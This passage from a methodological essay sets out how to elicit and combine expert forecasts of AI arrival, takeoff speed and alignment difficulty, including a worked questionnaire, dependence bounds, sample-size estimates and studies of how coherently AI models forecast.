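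A deeper problem is that skill at these questions may not carry over to superintelligence. The nuclear seed questions concerned the same kinds of physical quantities as the real ones, but someone could understand today's language models perfectly and still be wrong about a new paradigm, which is the case that Byrnes and others worry about. In their 2018 guide, Werner and colleagues call an elicitation successful if it faithfully captures what experts believe, and they warn that the result may still be unreliable if the experts know little. For AI, equal weights seem the safer default. Seed questions would still be useful for training respondents and for showing readers how the group performs on questions with known answers.

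### Reporting bounds instead of a single number

If respondents can't judge dependence at all, an analyst who picks a value in the middle risks an arbitrary answer. The Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear accidents published in 1975, did this for the chance that three adjacent control rods would all fail to enter the reactor. It estimated a one in a thousand chance of failure for each rod. The chance that all three fail is then one in a billion if the failures are independent and one in a thousand if they always occur together. The study multiplied these two limits and took the square root, which gave one in a million. Cooke recounts that a review panel said the arbitrariness of this method "boggles the mind".

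An analyst can instead report the limits, as *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) does for models whose marginals and dependence are both partly unknown. Each uncertain marginal becomes a probability box, a pair of curves between which the true cumulative distribution must lie. The analyst cuts each box into slices and finds the lowest and highest result the model can give for each combination of slices. The analyst then uses an optimisation program to search for the ways of assigning probability to these combinations that make a bad outcome most and least likely, without changing the marginals.

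Iskandar's example is a decision about how many imported animals to test for disease. The marginals are vague for the infection rate and the cost of an outbreak, but precise for the accuracy of the test. If the quantities are assumed to be independent, the probability of an expected loss above 3 million is between 0 and 47.7%. The upper limit rises to 50.2% if the dependence between the infection rate and the outbreak cost is left open, and to 52.5% if the unknown dependence is instead between those two quantities and the test's accuracy.

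Unknown dependence therefore adds at most about 5 percentage points, while nearly all of the range comes from the vague marginals. The exact differences are unreliable, because one scenario that permits more kinds of dependence has a slightly lower upper limit for the median loss than one that permits fewer. That should be impossible and probably reflects approximation error. But the general point also applies to AI. If someone can say only that the chance of hard alignment is between 20% and 90%, asking carefully about its link with takeoff won't narrow their estimate of total risk much.

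Dependence matters more when the marginals are precise. In the invented catastrophe example, the marginals alone leave a wide range for total risk, but even vague answers about dependence narrow that range.

| What the respondent can say about the link | Total risk of catastrophe | Benefit of a waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.7% to 26.5% | 0 to 6 points |
| A fast takeoff doesn't make hard alignment less likely | 20.1% to 26.5% | 3 to 6 points |
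| Alignment is 60 to 80% likely to be hard if takeoff is fast | 21.4% to 23.9% | 3.6 to 4.8 points |

The last column uses the earlier assumptions about a waiting period. If its drawbacks are as bad as 2 points of added risk, a lawmaker who can say nothing about the link can't tell whether waiting is worthwhile. One option Iskandar discusses is to choose the policy with the best worst case. That would favour waiting, since its worst case is equivalent to a 22.5% risk, compared with 26.5% without it. But a lawmaker who accepts only the second row doesn't need this rule, because waiting is then worth at least 3 points whatever the exact correlation.

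## A questionnaire for the three AI quantities, worked through

A questionnaire can be useful without eliciting a complete joint distribution, because even a vague answer about dependence can narrow a risk estimate. If it splits arrival date, takeoff duration and alignment difficulty at each respondent's own medians, each half has a 50% probability by definition. Four more numbers, one for each pair of quantities and one for all three together, determine the probabilities of all eight combinations. Most of the effort goes into making sure that respondents and analysts understand those four numbers in the same way.

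### The procedure

1. Fix the definitions and background conditions, because people with different milestones in mind can create a false link between timelines and takeoff.
2. Ask for the three marginals, since the later questions refer to each respondent's medians. Werner and colleagues warn that experts may refuse to judge dependence if the analyst skips this step, because they will regard the process as flawed.
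3. Ask what could affect more than one of the quantities before asking for any probabilities of combinations. This reduces the risk that a vivid story drives the answers.
4. Ask about each pair in two formats, because a large gap between the answers exposes misunderstandings.
5. Ask about the three-way combination, which the pairs leave open.
6. Show the respondent a table of what the answers imply and allow revisions, since a table like this made people's answers much more coherent in Moskowitz and Sarin's experiment.
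7. Publish each person's answers and reasons, before and after revision, because an average can show a link that nobody believes in.

### Definitions and wording

The respondent first reads three definitions:

- **Arrival** is the date on which an AI system, working without human help, first does better than leading human researchers on at least 45 of 50 unpublished AI research projects. A panel named in advance sets the projects and marks the results without knowing who did the work.
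- **Takeoff duration** is the time from arrival until an AI system first beats the best human teams on at least 45 of 50 projects in ten fields, from biology to military strategy, even though the human teams have 100 times as long.
- **Alignment difficulty** is the number of researcher-years, counted from today, that it would take to make the first system to pass the second test reliably do what its developers intend. Assume that people as able as today's alignment researchers do all the work, using the AI tools of December 2026. Count all the necessary work, whether or not anyone will have time to do it.

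The respondent should also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development for safety. Otherwise, someone who expects signs that alignment is hard to provoke a pause would associate hard alignment with a slow takeoff for purely political reasons. Background assumptions can easily change a causal judgement. In an example from Einhorn and Hogarth that Werner and colleagues quote, a hammer hits a watch and the glass breaks. Most people blame the hammer, but they are more likely to blame faulty glass if they hear that this happened during testing at a watch factory.

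The main questions follow, with the medians of an invented respondent filled in:

1. "What is the probability that arrival ever happens? If it does, what is the probability that an AI system ever passes the second test? From now on, assume that both happen."
2. "By what date is there a 10% chance that arrival will have happened? A 50% chance? A 90% chance?" The questions about takeoff duration and alignment difficulty have the same form.
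3. "What could you learn that would change your forecasts of at least two of the three quantities? Which way would each forecast move? Which of your reasons come from the same source?"
4. "Suppose you learn that arrival came before July 2030, and nothing else. What is the probability that takeoff lasts less than two years?"
5. "Suppose you learn only that takeoff lasted less than two years. What is the probability that alignment takes more than 20,000 researcher-years?"
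6. "Suppose you learn only that arrival came before July 2030. What is the probability that alignment takes more than 20,000 researcher-years?"
7. "Suppose you learn both that arrival came before July 2030 and that takeoff lasted less than two years. What is the probability that alignment takes more than 20,000 researcher-years?"

The questions say "learn" because they ask for ordinary conditional forecasts, not for the effect of a law that delayed arrival.

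For arrival and takeoff, the second format uses dates and durations. The respondent's 10th percentile for arrival is January 2028, so the interviewer asks, "If arrival came in January 2028, what would your median for takeoff duration be?" Suppose the respondent originally gave takeoff a 10% chance of lasting less than six months. Under the normal copula, an answer of 65% to question 4 then implies a median of about 13 months. The respondent says 18 months, which corresponds to 57%. After seeing both figures, they decide that 18 months was too cautious and keep the 65%.

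Alignment difficulty has no familiar unit, so the two pairs that include it use the seven-point verbal scale instead. The scale is too coarse to confirm a weak relationship, since an answer of 55% falls about halfway between "none" and "slightly positive". But it will show if a respondent has confused fast takeoffs with long ones.

### From three pairs to one combination

Call arrival "early", takeoff "fast" and alignment "hard" if they fall in the respondent's own earlier, faster and harder halves, and "late", "slow" and "easy" otherwise. The respondent gives these answers:

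- P(fast | early) = 0.65
- P(hard | fast) = 0.60
- P(hard | early) = 0.55

These probabilities pass the consistency check for three median answers. Halving each one gives the chance that both things happen, which is 0.325 for early and fast, 0.30 for fast and hard, and 0.275 for early and hard.

Let t be the probability of early arrival, fast takeoff and hard alignment together. The probabilities of the other seven combinations follow by subtraction. For example, the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.5. Subtracting the probability of a fast takeoff with early arrival (0.325) and that of a fast takeoff with hard alignment (0.30) removes t twice, so we add t back once. The probability of a fast takeoff with late arrival and easy alignment is therefore 0.5 − 0.325 − 0.30 + t, or t − 0.125.

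| Combination | Probability | Lowest possible | Normal copula | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, fast, hard | t | 12.5% | 20% | 27.5% |
| Early, fast, easy | 0.325 − t | 20% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Late, fast, hard | 0.30 − t | 17.5% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Early, slow, hard | 0.275 − t | 15% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Late, fast, easy | t − 0.125 | 0% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Early, slow, easy | t − 0.10 | 2.5% | 10% | 17.5% |
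| Late, slow, hard | t − 0.075 | 5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Late, slow, easy | 0.40 − t | 27.5% | 20% | 12.5% |

No probability can be negative, so t must be at least 0.125 and at most 0.275. The normal copula makes "early, fast, hard" exactly as likely as its opposite, "late, slow, easy", so t equals 0.40 − t, which gives 20%. The general formula for three normal variables gives the same result. The Pearson correlations are sin(0.15π) = 0.45, sin(0.10π) = 0.31 and sin(0.05π) = 0.16, and

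t = 1/8 + (0.15π + 0.10π + 0.05π) / 4π = 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.20.

If the three quantities were independent, t would be 0.5³ = 12.5%. This happens to be the lowest possible value here, so a respondent who considers all three pairs positively linked can still give the three-way combination a probability of 12.5% without contradicting their other answers.

### What the three-way question adds

Question 7 asks for t divided by 0.325. Any answer from 38.5% to 84.6% is consistent with the pairwise probabilities, and the normal copula implies 61.5%. The respondent says 75%, perhaps because early arrival, fast takeoff and hard alignment all sound like bad news. The interviewer then shows what that answer implies for the other cases.

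| Chance that alignment is hard if | First answer | Normal copula | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrival is early and takeoff is fast | 75% | 62% | 55% |
| arrival is early and takeoff is slow | 18% | 43% | 55% |
| arrival is late and takeoff is fast | 32% | 57% | 69% |
| arrival is late and takeoff is slow | 52% | 38% | 32% |
| **Chance of early, fast and hard** | **24%** | **20%** | **18%** |

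All three columns fit the same answers about pairs. But in question 3 the respondent named a new AI paradigm as a common cause, and expected it to come late, if at all, and to bring both a fast takeoff and hard alignment. The 32% in the third row contradicts this, so the respondent lowers their answer to question 7 to 55%. The table now matches their reasoning that takeoff speed is unrelated to alignment difficulty if AI arrives early, but strongly related if it arrives late. No single set of three correlations in a normal copula can express that belief.

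The revision would also matter to a lawmaker considering a compulsory waiting period, because such a law would help most if AI arrives late, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard. The respondent's probability for that combination rises from about 6% to 12%.

The interviewer should present the table as frequencies, such as 179 of 1,000 futures, and collect the first answer to question 7 before revealing the permitted range. A respondent who sees "38.5% to 84.6%" first may choose a number in the middle.

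### Keeping takeoff speed out of alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty is the hardest of the three to define, because several natural measures depend partly on takeoff speed. One candidate is the work needed to build an aligned system divided by the work needed to build an equally capable unaligned one. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years however long capability research takes. If capability research takes 10,000 researcher-years, the ratio is 1.1. If a discovery cuts capability research to 100, the ratio is 11. Fast takeoff would then be correlated with hard alignment even though the alignment work was the same in both cases.

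Calendar time has the opposite flaw. AI that speeds up all research tenfold would shorten both takeoff and the time alignment takes, so alignment would look easier in a fast takeoff. The definition therefore holds the researchers' tools fixed at those of December 2026. It also counts work from today, because counting only the work left at arrival would make alignment look easier on long timelines, when people would have done more of it by then.

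Takeoff speed can still matter in one way under this definition, because a fast takeoff could produce a different kind of system. The questionnaire is meant to elicit beliefs about that possibility.

The drawback is that nobody will observe the answer. A panel could determine the answers under the first two definitions, although the second test might be hard to run in a world with superintelligence. But if AI helps solve alignment, nobody will know how long people would have taken with 2026 tools. Researcher-years also suit steady work better than a problem that needs one great insight. Respondents who think alignment needs such an insight could use the ten-step scale, because the pair questions only require dividing difficulty into an easier and a harder half.

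### Respondents who reject a milestone

Question 1 lets people who think AI will never pass one of the tests take the survey, and it shows how much of each respondent's probability the other answers cover. If the invented respondent gives arrival a 70% chance, and the second test an 80% chance given arrival, the table covers 56% of their probability. Their 18% for early, fast and hard then becomes 10% overall.

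Someone who gives arrival a 2% chance can still answer the remaining questions, but has had little reason to think about them. Analysts should report such answers separately rather than drop them, since dropping sceptics could change the correlations among those who remain. Other respondents may object to the milestone, for example because they expect AI to surpass people in biology decades before military strategy. They could answer for a milestone of their own, as long as analysts don't average their answers with everyone else's.

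### Time per respondent

The full questionnaire asks for 18 numbers, plus common causes and revisions, and would probably take about an hour. Werner and colleagues note that asking for marginals and dependence in one session is likely to tire experts, but arranging two sessions is difficult and costly. A compromise is to collect the marginals through an online form and use the interview for everything else.

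A short version needs only three medians and the answers to questions 4 to 7, and might take 15 minutes. It would suit a large survey but leave out the tails. Organisers would probably have to write their own software for either version. Mikkola and colleagues report that many elicitation methods handle distributions one at a time instead of jointly and are still too difficult for non-statisticians.

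### How many respondents a survey needs

Suppose respondents' average answer to one of the pair questions is 55%, a modest dependence equivalent to a Pearson correlation of 0.16. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that average from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, a survey needs about

7.85 × (s/5)² respondents,

where s is the standard deviation of their answers in percentage points and 5 is the distance from 50%.

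The 1997 pilot with business students gives some idea of s. Their errors on the weakest of the three correlations correspond to a standard deviation of about 13 points on a median question. If AI forecasters also have real disagreements with a standard deviation of 15 points, s is about 20.

| Average answer | s = 15 | s = 20 | s = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 71 | 126 | 197 |
| 60% | 18 | 32 | 50 |

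A survey of 126 people is feasible, but several things would raise the number needed. Testing all three pairs, with a stricter significance threshold to account for the extra tests, takes about 170 people. Colleagues also influence one another, so if ten people take part from each organisation and their answers have a correlation of only 0.05, the survey needs about 180 people instead of 126. Showing that two groups, such as academics and company researchers, differ by 5 points takes about 250 people in each group.

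A larger sample won't reveal opposite views that cancel out in the average, but having each person answer in both formats can help. If errors in the two formats are unrelated, the covariance between people's two answers, converted to the same scale, estimates how much people really disagree with each other.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could also answer the questionnaire, and they now forecast short-term events about as accurately as good human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*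 reaches a similar conclusion on a different set of questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI has caught up. Its *Not So Fast* argues that Metaculus's professionals have won all of Metaculus's quarterly contests "by a large margin", but the summer result contradicts this. Its stronger objection is that the questions are short-term. Success at predicting events a few months away is weak evidence that a model can estimate how takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are related.

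### Whether their conditional forecasts fit together

Coherence is easier to test because it requires no outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether forecasters follow the chain rule that this questionnaire relies on, which says that the probability of P, times that of Q given P, times that of R given both, should equal the probability of all three. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 30% of one set of questions and 54% of another. A failure meant an inconsistency at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. Forecasters that did better on conditional checks also tended to be more accurate.

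That model is now two years old, and the best recent ones are much more coherent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short records, such as a fault inspection log, and asked in separate conversations for the probability of an event, the probabilities of its possible causes, and the probability of the event given each cause. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the stated probability of the event differed from the one implied by the other answers by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro remained inconsistent when Potash reworded the questions. Within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be less accurate.

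The same check works on people. If a respondent gives hard alignment a 60% chance after a fast takeoff, they should give it 40% after a slow one, because their overall chance is 50%. An interviewer could ask about a slow takeoff later and see whether the two answers add up to 100%.

Joint questions are harder for models too. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about future share returns and calculated the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against their answers. This profit equals the size of the smallest change that would make the stated probabilities coherent. It varied about a hundredfold between models. In further tests on the most coherent model, the profit rose when the questions linked two shares or several days, but nearly vanished when the model answered all 14 questions about one share's next-day return in a single prompt.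 Irrelevant remarks increased it, especially a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. An analyst should therefore ask a model all the questions together and hide the human respondents' answers from it.

### Repairing inconsistent answers

Software can easily find the nearest coherent answers. The earlier respondent, who was persuaded by three conflicting arguments, gave 80%, 80% and 40% for the three pairs, although the first two answers meant the third had to be at least 60%. Moving each answer by the same amount until they are coherent gives about 73%, 73% and 47%. But the respondent may not believe any of these figures, since the mistake could be in just one answer.

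Experiments with AI forecasters support this caution. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove particular inconsistencies and found no reliable improvement in accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) instead trained a second model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts before revising them. This reduced inconsistency by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent values improved the score by only 2.8%, and using their method without the reasoning improved it by only 2.7%. Their method covers opposites, sets of alternatives and events that imply one another, but not conditional probabilities. Even so, the result suggests that an interviewer should go back to a respondent's reasons to decide which number to change.

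### What AI could do in this survey

For now, AI systems look more useful as assistants than as respondents. They could check answers during the interview and suggest common causes that respondents have overlooked. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) used language models similarly, to identify causal links and build Bayesian networks. It would be best to show such suggestions only after respondents have listed their own causes, so that they don't all end up with the same list.

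An analyst could also use a model to test the wording cheaply. Potash's run of 1,590 prompts with GPT-6.1 Sol cost $4. If a model's answers change a lot when the analyst rewords the definition of alignment difficulty, people may well read the two versions differently too.

*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) found that models' estimates were useful starting points for Bayesian networks, which data could then correct. When models are survey respondents, their estimates about takeoff can't be corrected this way, because nobody has data on takeoffs. Models have also learned from many of the same essays as the human respondents, so agreement between them adds little evidence, and a thousand answers from one model are not comparable to a sample of a thousand experts. If a survey includes models, it should publish their answers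 separately and leave them out of the human average.
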